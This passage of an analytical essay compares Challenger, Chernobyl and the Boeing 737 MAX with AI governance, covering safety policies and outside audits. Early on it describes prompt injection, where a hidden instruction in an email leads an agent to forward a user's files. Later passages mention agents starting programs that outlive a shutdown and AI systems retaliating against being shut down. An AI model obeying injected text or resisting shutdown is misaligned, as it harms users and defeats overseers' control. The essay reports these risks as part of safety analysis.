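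The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea of normalization of deviance to AI agents. In December 2025, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the main argument of Rehberger's essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), which is that companies increasingly let agents take important actions after reading unchecked text, although language models do not follow instructions reliably. For example, if someone asks an agent to summarise their email and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, the agent may obey it. This attack is an example of prompt injection.

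Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax their precautions or stop asking a person to approve each action. Rehberger writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison had long worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm.

The reasoning closely resembles Mulloy's appeal to 24 flights, and it may be even weaker for agents. Unlike cold weather, an attacker can wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing. A thousand safe sessions without an attacker are therefore very little evidence that the agent would be safe when attacked.

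However, an agent's user can often limit the damage in ways a shuttle crew could not. An agent that can read email but not send it cannot forward anything, even if it follows a hidden instruction to do so. Companies may also reasonably accept small, reversible errors in return for convenience. Rehberger's argument is strongest where a company stops requiring human approval for irreversible actions only because nothing has gone wrong so far.

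### Four mechanisms in AI companies

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues applied the concept to whole companies. They took four mechanisms from research on organisational failures and argued that all four are at work in the leading AI developers.

| Mechanism | In the shuttle programme | In AI companies, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle to release |
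| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight made erosion more acceptable | Good test results and quiet releases count as proof of safety |
| Structural secrecy | Senior officials did not hear about the O-ring dispute | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
| Weakened independent oversight | Safety staff reported to managers under pressure to launch | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

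Barkett and colleagues also draw on the Three Mile Island accident and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work. They accept that such cases cannot show how often the mechanisms end in disaster.

The evidence from AI companies is uneven. Readers can easily confirm that developers write their own safety policies, and several safety researchers have publicly resigned, complaining that their employers put products first. But the paper supports its claim that people who urge caution now bear the burden of proof with four works, three of which date from 2014 to 2018. These discuss an AI race in general and cannot show how companies decide on releases today. The paper has nothing comparable to the testimony about the teleconference, because nobody outside the companies has that kind of record.

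The concept is also harder to apply to AI. NASA had a clear standard, that hot gas should not touch the O-rings, and anyone could measure how far a ring departed from it. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no such mature standard, so common industry practice becomes the baseline. Relying on that baseline may be dangerous in itself, but it makes it hard to say what a company has deviated from.

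Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits too. Their observations are consistent with normalization of deviance, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions, and "consistency is not proof". Inspectors could measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's strange behaviour is a warning or normal. AI developers are also much more aware of their risks than NASA was. They employ large safety teams and discuss the dangers publicly, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness helps if the pressures stay the same.

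Some of their recommendations would be useful even if their diagnosis is wrong. They want companies to answer safety objections in writing and to pass them to someone outside the chain of command responsible for the release. They also think each stage of a release should require new evidence of safety, and that the people who can stop it should be independent of those who want to ship it. The first rule would have required a reply to the memos of 1978 and 1979, and might have brought the January 1986 dispute to officials who could have delayed the launch.

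### Testing the claim on a safety policy

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether AI developers are learning or coming to accept deviance as normal. Researchers would collect successive versions of the developers' safety policies and record whether each change followed new safety information or a competitor's move. Barkett and colleagues expect companies that are learning to clarify or strengthen the thresholds at which they require more protection. If deviance is becoming normal, they expect the wording to become more permissive and exceptions that depend on competitors to become more firmly established.

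Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the safeguards a model needs to its capabilities, is a natural case for this comparison. The company introduced a comprehensive rewrite of the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* covered the change that month. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

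On one reading, this is what we would expect from normalization. The company relaxed a commitment, and whether it pauses now depends partly on its rivals' progress, which doesn't affect whether its own model is safe. An engineer who believed the safeguards were inadequate could no longer count on that reason alone to stop the work.

On the other reading, Anthropic had learned that a pause by one developer may do little good if less careful ones continue, and that a promise a company would not keep gives the public false assurance. The new policy also requires Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, which could give outsiders more to examine than the old pledge did.

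The first reading fits the proposed test better, because the change refers explicitly to competitors. But the test works only if news about competitors is separate from information about safety, and it isn't for a company that believes it is in a dangerous race. The resemblance to NASA is also imperfect, because NASA kept its standard on paper while its managers waived it flight after flight, whereas Anthropic publicly changed the standard itself. Deliberately weighing safety against competition may be wrong, but it is closer to the calculation that Vaughan rejected as an explanation for Challenger than to the gradual drift she described.

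A single revision cannot show a pattern. Researchers would need many revisions from several companies, ideally judged by people who did not know what competitors had released at the time.

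## Chernobyl: a reactor whose operators did not know its worst behaviour

Challenger's crew had not heard about the trouble with the seals, but nothing they did in the cockpit could affect it. Three months later, the operators of the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine were running a machine with a hazard they did not know about. Early on 26 April 1986, they pressed the emergency shutdown button, and seconds later the reactor exploded. Its designers had known for more than two years that a shutdown could briefly raise the reactor's power.

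The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), met Soviet specialists in Vienna in August 1986. Its *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, largely accepted their view that the operators had caused the disaster by breaking rules. INSAG revised this judgement in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, which also contains a report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg.

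### How steam strengthened the reaction

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type in which water boils as it cools the fuel, and graphite slows the neutrons. In most other power reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. If it boils away, too few neutrons are slow enough to split uranium easily, and the reaction weakens. In an RBMK, the graphite keeps slowing neutrons without the water. The main effect of losing water is that fewer neutrons are absorbed, so steam can strengthen the reaction. The stronger reaction produces more heat, which produces more steam.

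Engineers call steam bubbles voids, and the strength of their effect on the reaction the void coefficient. In an RBMK, it depended on the age of the fuel. A newly loaded reactor contained about 200 extra absorbers, and steam slightly weakened its reaction. As the fuel burned up, the operators removed most of these absorbers to get more energy out of it, but this made the void coefficient large and positive, meaning that steam strengthened the reaction. Shteynberg's commission collected measurements from three reactors. In the table, a value of 1 equals the gap between a steady reaction and prompt criticality, the point at which delayed neutrons no longer limit how fast the reaction grows.

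| Reactor | Void coefficient with about 180–215 extra absorbers | With 32–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Leningrad 1 | −0.22 | +5.1 |
| Chernobyl 1 | −0.16 | +4.9 |
| Chernobyl 2 | −0.38 | +5.3 |

If all the water turned to steam, the reactor could therefore go far past prompt criticality. The designers had calculated that the reaction would grow at first and then die away as the tubes emptied, so they expected the reactor to shut itself down.

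The reactor was most dangerous at low power, where an outsider might expect it to be safest. At normal power, other effects outweighed the effect of steam, mainly because hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting. At low power, the effect of steam could be stronger. On the night of the accident, the water entered the core only about 3°C below boiling and there was little steam, so a small rise in heat could greatly increase the volume of steam. The commission found no calculations or measurements of the void coefficient below half power, and no rule against running the reactor in that range.

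### Shutdown rods that could raise the power

The operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods, most of which entered the core from above. Below the part that absorbed neutrons, nearly all of these carried a length of graphite, which kept water out of the channel when the operators withdrew the rod. This made the absorber more effective when it came back. People often speak of "graphite tips", but the graphite was about 4.5 metres long in a core 7 metres high. A shutdown from full withdrawal went as follows:

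1. At the start, the graphite hung in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and another 1.25 metres below.
2. On the emergency signal, the rod moved down at about 0.4 metres per second.
3. At the top of the core, the absorber entered and weakened the reaction. At the bottom, the graphite pushed out water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, and strengthened it.
4. The graphite needed about 3 seconds to push out the water below it. Full insertion of the rod took 18 seconds.

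A single rod did little harm this way, but many rods lowered together from the top could do a lot of harm. The core was also large enough for its upper and lower halves to behave almost like separate reactors, so weakening the reaction in one did not quickly weaken it in the other.

Rods that were already partly inserted could start to absorb neutrons at once, and the operators had a rule that should have kept enough of them in the core. It concerned the operating reactivity margin, which expresses how much the inserted rods are absorbing as a number of standard rods. Below 26 rods, the operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue. At 15 they had to shut the reactor down immediately. Studies after the accident found how much a shutdown depended on this number:

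| Margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strongly weakens the reaction |
| About 15 rods | Weakens it by less than the gap to prompt criticality in the first 6 seconds |
| 7 rods | Strengthens it for the first 8 seconds |

Nobody had explained this to the operators. They thought the margin was there to help them keep the power even across the core, and their written procedures treated it the same way. No alarm sounded when the margin fell too low. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk calculated it, and a full cycle of measurements took 10 to 15 minutes. The rule also required a shutdown just when shutting down was becoming less reliable.

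### The night of 25 to 26 April

The operators planned to run a safety test while shutting down the reactor for maintenance. If a plant loses its outside electricity, its pumps lose power until the diesel generators start. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the test was meant to show that a turbine could power the pumps during that gap as it spun down.

The operators began to reduce power at 1:06 a.m. on 25 April. At 2 p.m. the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at half power until after 11 p.m. Soon after midnight, while an operator was switching between automatic control systems, the power fell to about 30 megawatts of heat, roughly 1 percent of full output.

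The fall in power made the reactor much harder to control. Fission leads to the formation of xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons. A reactor at steady power destroys xenon as fast as it forms, but after a fall in power xenon builds up. To compensate, the operators withdrew more control rods, and by about 1 a.m. they had raised the power to 200 megawatts. The test plan called for 700 megawatts, but they went ahead with the test. At 1:22:30 the reactivity margin was equivalent to 8 control rods, but specialists worked this out only after the accident, from data on a magnetic tape.

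The test began at 1:23:04. Four of the eight pumps slowed with the turbine, and over the next 35 seconds the water flow fell by 10 to 15 percent. The commission found no rise in power during this time and nothing that required the operators to act. At 1:23:40 the senior control engineer pressed the shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was rising too fast.

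In one simulation, power after 6.5 seconds was either 31 or 64 times its starting level, depending on differences of up to 20 percent in its initial distribution through the core. Fuel reached the point of breaking up in 5 bundles in one case and 40 in the other. Three or four such bundles were enough to destroy the reactor. The space around the core could withstand the steam from two burst tubes, but steam from more could lift the 2,000-tonne cover, which would tear open the other tubes and jam the rods. At 1:24 the engineer logged severe shocks and noted that the rods had stopped before reaching the bottom.

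This sequence is probable but not proven. Soviet specialists compared 13 explanations, including sabotage, and found that only the rod effect agreed with the recorded data. The institute that designed the reactor confirmed that the rods shifted power towards the bottom of the core, but calculated that this alone would not have damaged the fuel. It suggested that something else, such as a problem with the pumps, must have contributed. INSAG considered the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and argued that the exact trigger matters little, since several weaknesses could each have caused a similar accident.

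Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, went to prison for his part in the accident and rejected even the revised account. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) disputed INSAG's claim that the high flow of water had brought boiling down to the bottom of the core. He had an obvious personal interest, but his objection concerns how the conditions arose and does not change how dangerous the rods' design was.

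### What the designers knew

The warnings went back at least to November 1975, when an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, damaged fuel and released radioactivity. In 1976, specialists recommended a faster shutdown system, but nobody had installed one at Chernobyl by 1986. Chernobyl's staff were not told the real causes of the Leningrad accident.

In late 1983, engineers measured the rod effect while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl 4 itself. They proposed longer rods and a limit on how many the operators could withdraw completely. The chief design organisation then wrote to all the RBMK plants that it intended to allow at most 150 rods to be fully withdrawn and to require the rest to stay at least half a metre inside the core. It never added this limit to the operating procedures. INSAG attributed the inaction to a widespread belief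 that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

The designers did not keep the effect entirely secret, but they failed to tell the operators that the minimum number of inserted rods was a safety limit because it protected the shutdown system. They may not have fully understood this themselves. They knew that the hazard existed but had not worked out how large it was. The commission found that their proposed limit would still have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods, well below the 8 on the night of the accident.

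### From operator error to design

INSAG-7 overturned or changed several of the main charges against the operators.

| Charge in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could approve this, and it did not affect the accident |
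| They blocked a shutdown signal that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the signal might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They let the margin fall too low | They did, but the danger was much greater than INSAG had realised |

INSAG still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one they had planned for, and for leaving the emergency cooling disconnected for hours. But it now gave more weight to the reactor's design and to poor "safety culture", its own term for the attitudes and practices that make safety a priority throughout an organisation. INSAG thought the designers, managers and regulators lacked this culture as much as the operators did.

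The change affects what others can learn from Chernobyl. Shteynberg's commission described how operators could have reached much the same state without breaking a rule, so better discipline alone might not prevent another such accident. In its scenario, an automatic system reduces the power from full output while the margin is at its permitted 26 rods. Within about an hour, xenon could bring the margin below 15, and a shutdown could then cause a similar disaster. Psychologists had also found that the Chernobyl staff were typical of Soviet nuclear workers. Representatives of the institute responsible for the reactor's science later conceded that "the safety of nuclear power plants cannot be based on instructions".

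The repairs support the second explanation, because they would not have been an obvious priority if the problem had been an undisciplined crew. Within six weeks of the accident, and before the Vienna meeting, Soviet engineers had announced extra absorbers and a minimum margin of 30 rods. They later removed the water columns below the graphite and installed additional rods that could enter the core in 2.5 seconds.

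The author compares the reactor's shutdown button to the means of stopping a powerful AI agent. If the developer has tested the agent's shutdown only under ordinary conditions, it may fail when people need it, for instance after the agent has started other programs that keep running without it. The developer may still feel safe because they believe someone can always stop the agent.

### The argument from narrow margins

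Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky draw a different parallel from nuclear physics in "A Cursed Problem", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that some engineering problems are especially hard because the process is fast, amplifies itself and leaves little room for error, and they expect advanced AI to be such a problem. According to the book's online supplement, people have to bring a nuclear reaction very close to the danger point before it is useful, and a further increase of 0.65 percent makes it explode.

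Soares and Yudkowsky also note that Fermi avoided many complications in Chicago by keeping the power far below a useful level. Steam and xenon were two such complications at Chernobyl. The gap to prompt criticality was as small as ever, but the reactor's state determined how easily it could cross that gap, and the operators could not see this on their instruments.

A reactor's danger depends more on the direction of its feedback than on the width of its margin. Ordinary power reactors all work within a similarly narrow margin, and most are stable because a rise in power weakens the reaction. The same applies to AI, where shortages of chips and slow experiments could restrain progress even if systems that help design their successors speed it up.

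Soares and Yudkowsky partly answer this in their dialogue about the mysterious bricks. One speaker says that every self-reinforcing process eventually reaches a limit, and the other replies that a bullet's speed has a limit too, but the bullet still pierces skin. This is a good reason not to rely on the mere existence of a limit, but it gives no estimate of where the limit for AI lies.

### One bad design or a dangerous technology

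The European Nuclear Society states that the RBMK could not have obtained a licence outside the Soviet Union. It also states that no other type of reactor combines a graphite moderator with water cooling, which is slightly too strong, since the N Reactor at Hanford in the United States did too. Unlike in the RBMK, steam weakens the reaction in most of the world's reactors, so Chernobyl is much better evidence against the RBMK than against nuclear power. Similarly, a disaster with one AI system might reveal a design flaw that other systems do not share.

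According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals emphasised at the time how the RBMK differed from their own reactors, but also repeated the Soviet account that blamed human error. Both messages were reassuring. The claim that the RBMK was different was largely correct because of its design flaws, but blaming human error drew attention away from those flaws.

Soares and Yudkowsky come closest to answering this when they argue that a builder has to understand a reactor well enough to arrange its materials so that overheating slows the reaction. Better designs existed because physicists had this understanding, and Soares and Yudkowsky think nobody has anything comparable for AI. They accept that a dangerous technology can have safe designs, but ask how AI developers would recognise one. Today's leading AI models are also large neural networks trained in similar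 ways, so a flaw in their shared design could affect most of them at once, whereas the RBMK was one of several reactor types.

Soviet planners compared three reactor types for Chernobyl, and the RBMK came out worst on engineering and economic grounds. In 1968 the responsible ministries approved a gas-cooled reactor instead, but they switched to the RBMK the next year because its equipment was easier to obtain. The technical parallel with AI is weak if AI has no equivalent of the steam effect, but any industry can choose an available design over a safer one, or fail to warn of a known hazard.

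### Warnings of an "AI Chernobyl"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, mostly uses Chernobyl to convey the size of a disaster and the shock it would cause. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he says the unnamed head of an AI company believes an event on this scale is "the best we can hope for". The executive reasons that only such a disaster would bring regulation, and that without regulation a much bigger one would end humanity. Russell adds that company heads who tried to slow down would be replaced.

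The scenarios in that interview include people using AI as a weapon and AI systems retaliating against an attempt to shut them down. They involve thousands or millions of deaths. Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths start at a few thousand, so "Chernobyl-scale" covers events far worse than Chernobyl itself.

At a summit in early 2026, Russell said that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could jolt world leaders into acting on AI safety, according to NDTV. In June he asked in the Guardian whether regulation would have to wait for such a disaster, judging by the title of AInauten's summary of his article, *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?* Geoffrey Hinton later expressed the same expectation when he said that AI has not yet had its Chernobyl.

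Madhyamam Online reports that Russell also sees Chernobyl as a warning about secrecy, weak governance and ignored safety protocols. INSAG-7 strongly supports the first two points. The third is accurate if it includes the designers, whose reactor violated Soviet safety standards, but misleading if it means only the operators, because following their procedures would not reliably have protected them.

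Chernobyl partly supports the hope that a disaster would bring reform. The reactors were changed, and governments adopted two international conventions on nuclear accidents within five months. But the IAEA's director general wrote in his foreword to INSAG-7 that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, the American accident of 1979. The experts who met in Vienna after Chernobyl also depended on the Soviet delegation, which did not tell them about the flaw in the rods. Investigators of an AI disaster might similarly depend on the company that built the system, and a law passed in the first months could address the wrong cause.

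## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation its pilots had not been told about

Chernobyl's operators knew they had a shutdown system, but not that it could raise the reactor's power. The pilots of the first Boeing 737 MAX airliners did not even know about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from them. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and 346 people died.

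*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of how this came about. Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's harsher judgements of people's motives are open to dispute, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

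### Larger engines on an old airframe

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, which dated from 1967. At that time passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews loaded luggage by hand, so the 737 was built low. The previous generation's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with 28 on Boeing's 787. The new engines did not fit in the same place, so Boeing had to change their position and housing.

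The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing found that when the angle was already high, the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further. It made some changes to the aircraft's shape and added MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

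*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the original version of the automation worked. The NTSB investigates accidents in the United States and is separate from the FAA, which approves aircraft.

1. MCAS was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, as they normally are soon after take-off.
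2. If an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a limit that depended on speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose.
3. When the reading fell below the limit, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

With a working sensor, this process corrects itself, because lowering the nose reduces the reading. But if the sensor reads 20 degrees too high, the reading may stay above the limit even when the nose is pointing at the ground. The aircraft had two sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare them.

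### How MCAS changed during development

Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds. The aircraft did not yet meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall, so in March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of those who approved it. He later told the House committee that he had not known then that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

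Others at Boeing had noticed both problems. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but added that pilots fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position. This is close to what happened on both accident flights.

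Accounts differ on whether Boeing checked MCAS again after the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says it did not, but the NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and saw no reason to classify it as more serious. The most likely explanation is that Boeing repeated the simulator assessment but not its analysis of what could make MCAS fail. In a later presentation to the FAA, Boeing confirmed that it had completed the failure analysis before the redesign and had not updated it.

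Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who gave permission did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with an option on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In 2016 the FAA provisionally approved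 computer-based training, which it thought would take about two hours.

### Three flights with a faulty sensor

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor's readings were about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening to the stabiliser. On his advice the crew used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The captain reported several of the warnings he had seen, but did not report that he had needed the switches.

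The next morning the same aircraft took off with another crew as Lion Air flight 610. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The FAA had already told airlines how to respond to such a fault, and the crew did cut power to the stabiliser motor. But MCAS had already moved the stabiliser, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the nose up. Flight recorder data suggest that they restored power about half a minute before the crash. They raised the nose twice with brief electric commands, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again.

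| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | MCAS activations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | About 20° higher | Several | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° higher | More than 20 | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° higher | 4 | 157 people died |

### The pilots Boeing had in mind

Aircraft makers classify possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how strict the requirements are for design, pilot procedures and training. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest class, because it assumed the pilots would respond quickly and correctly. According to the NTSB, Boeing expected them to notice the nose dropping, the control column becoming heavier or the stabiliser's control wheel turning. It expected them to then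 correct the movement and, if it continued, follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting power to the stabiliser's motor.

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, which the rules did not require it to do. Michael Teal, the 737 MAX's chief project engineer, said he had always known a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene.

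This one test showed that a delay of a few seconds could turn a "major" failure into a catastrophic one, so the classification depended on the assumption about reaction time being right. The test cannot show how often pilots would be too slow. Boeing's documents call it a "slow reaction time scenario", which could also mean that the pilot waited on purpose.

Boeing had tested that assumption under unrealistic conditions. In its simulator tests, the stabiliser moved as MCAS would have moved it, and nothing else went wrong. In a real aircraft, the faulty sensor also affected other systems:

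- The captain's control column shook, which warns of a stall.
- The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and each disagreement had its own alert and checklist.
- On the Ethiopian flight, a general warning called a Master Caution came on as well.

MCAS also behaved differently from the fault that the runaway stabiliser procedure covered. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway by the stabiliser's continuous movement, but MCAS lowered the nose for up to about ten seconds at a time and, if the pilots countered it, waited five seconds before starting again. Each correction seemed to work, but the problem came back, and the manual did not explain why.

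The manual described an alert that would tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, which might have helped. But the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft, because the software had linked it to an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to correct it in 2020, and did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash. The 737 was also the only Boeing airliner without a central system to help pilots decide which warning to deal with first. Boeing had obtained an exception for the MAX by arguing that installing such a system would be impractical and expensive.

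*Safety board*, by Koenig and Krisher for the Associated Press, reports that Boeing maintained the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow an established procedure. The crew on 28 October showed that this was possible, though they had a third person in the cockpit to help. Critics also pointed to Lion Air's poor safety record, but both of its pilots on flight 610 had more than 4,000 hours on the 737. The Ethiopian captain also had more than 4,000, while his first officer had only 207. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected. The NTSB added that it was not judging the pilots' actions.

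In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The NTSB wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to reconsider any safety assessment that assumes pilots will respond immediately and correctly, taking into account every alarm the pilots might face at once. If pilots might respond differently, it wanted the manufacturer to change the design, the procedures or the training. It also wanted the FAA to develop ways of testing assumptions about pilots, and to require systems that tell pilots what to do first. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had pointed out in 2002 that nobody had a satisfactory way to estimate how likely pilots were to make a mistake with a particular design.

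### The FAA's forecast after the first crash

In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that if Boeing did not correct MCAS, the MAX would have more than 15 further fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people. The estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. The agency still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, expected by July 2019.

The decision looks reckless given the estimate of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft in 30 years, but it can look reasonable when the same figures are used to calculate the risk over the seven months until July. The estimate works out to one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. Only 387 of the aircraft were in use by March 2019. Even if all of them had flown for the full seven months, that would have been about 226 years of service, with roughly a 2 percent chance of a crash. The actual chance would have been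 somewhat higher, since airlines would not have had all 4,800 aircraft for the whole 30 years and the 15 crashes would therefore have occurred over fewer years of service.

The calculation was weak because the FAA also assumed, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. The expected number of crashes rises in proportion to this share. If half of all crews failed, the same calculation would give about one expected crash before July, instead of a 2 percent chance of one. Of the three crews now known to have faced the fault, two lost their aircraft. Three is a small sample, and other crews might have dealt with the fault without anyone recording it. But by December 2018 the FAA knew of one crew that had failed, and of a Boeing aircraft whose pilots had needed help.

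In the meantime, the FAA and Boeing relied on warnings to pilots. Neither named MCAS in the first notices they sent in November 2018, and the FAA had removed a mention of it from a draft. Boeing explained the system to airlines a few days later, after they asked. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

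### Certification by Boeing's own staff

The FAA delegates much of its checking to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design complies with its rules, while Boeing pays their salaries. In principle this leaves the work to people who know the aircraft well, but they may have to report problems with their own employer's product.

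The House committee documented four cases in the MAX programme in which representatives failed to pass on important information:

- One agreed in 2013 to the plan not to present MCAS as a new function.
- At least four knew about the ten-second test.
- One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not take them to the FAA.
- One knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft whose sensor alert did not work.

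In some of these cases, the people who stayed silent broke no rule. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Review by independent engineers did not always solve the problem. In February 2019 FAA specialists rejected Boeing's plan to remove copper foil that protected the 787's fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. An outside reviewer therefore needs both technical knowledge and enough authority to enforce a refusal.

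### Who checks AI developers

AI developers define, run and judge most of their own safety tests. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX. They point out that people mostly learn to evaluate the most advanced AI systems by building them, so outsiders fall further behind every year. They want evaluators who do not depend on the developer for money or access, and investigations like the NTSB's, with published findings.

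The comparison makes AI look more closely regulated than it is. Boeing's representatives acted on behalf of the FAA, and no airline could carry passengers on a MAX until the FAA had certified it. AI developers in the United States do not need such a certificate to release a model.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal for outside checks, in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, based on access to non-public information. They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because some details have to stay confidential and many need an expert to interpret them. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors under agreed terms. Most outside assessments of AI, by contrast, rely on public information, and when a developer does grant deeper access,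 it can influence what the assessors examine and publish.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all leading developers. At the second, which they propose as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more internal information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

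Access matters because an auditor who saw only what Boeing sent to the FAA would have missed the ten-second test. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and to withdraw a conclusion when an assumption no longer holds. Under that rule, the March 2016 redesign would have automatically invalidated the earlier failure analysis. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions. Doing so at Boeing might have revealed that the engineer approving MCAS did not know how it worked.

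Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. The paper openly discusses the risk that companies will corrupt the audits they pay for. Its proposed remedies include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, rules that prevent a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to supervise auditors.

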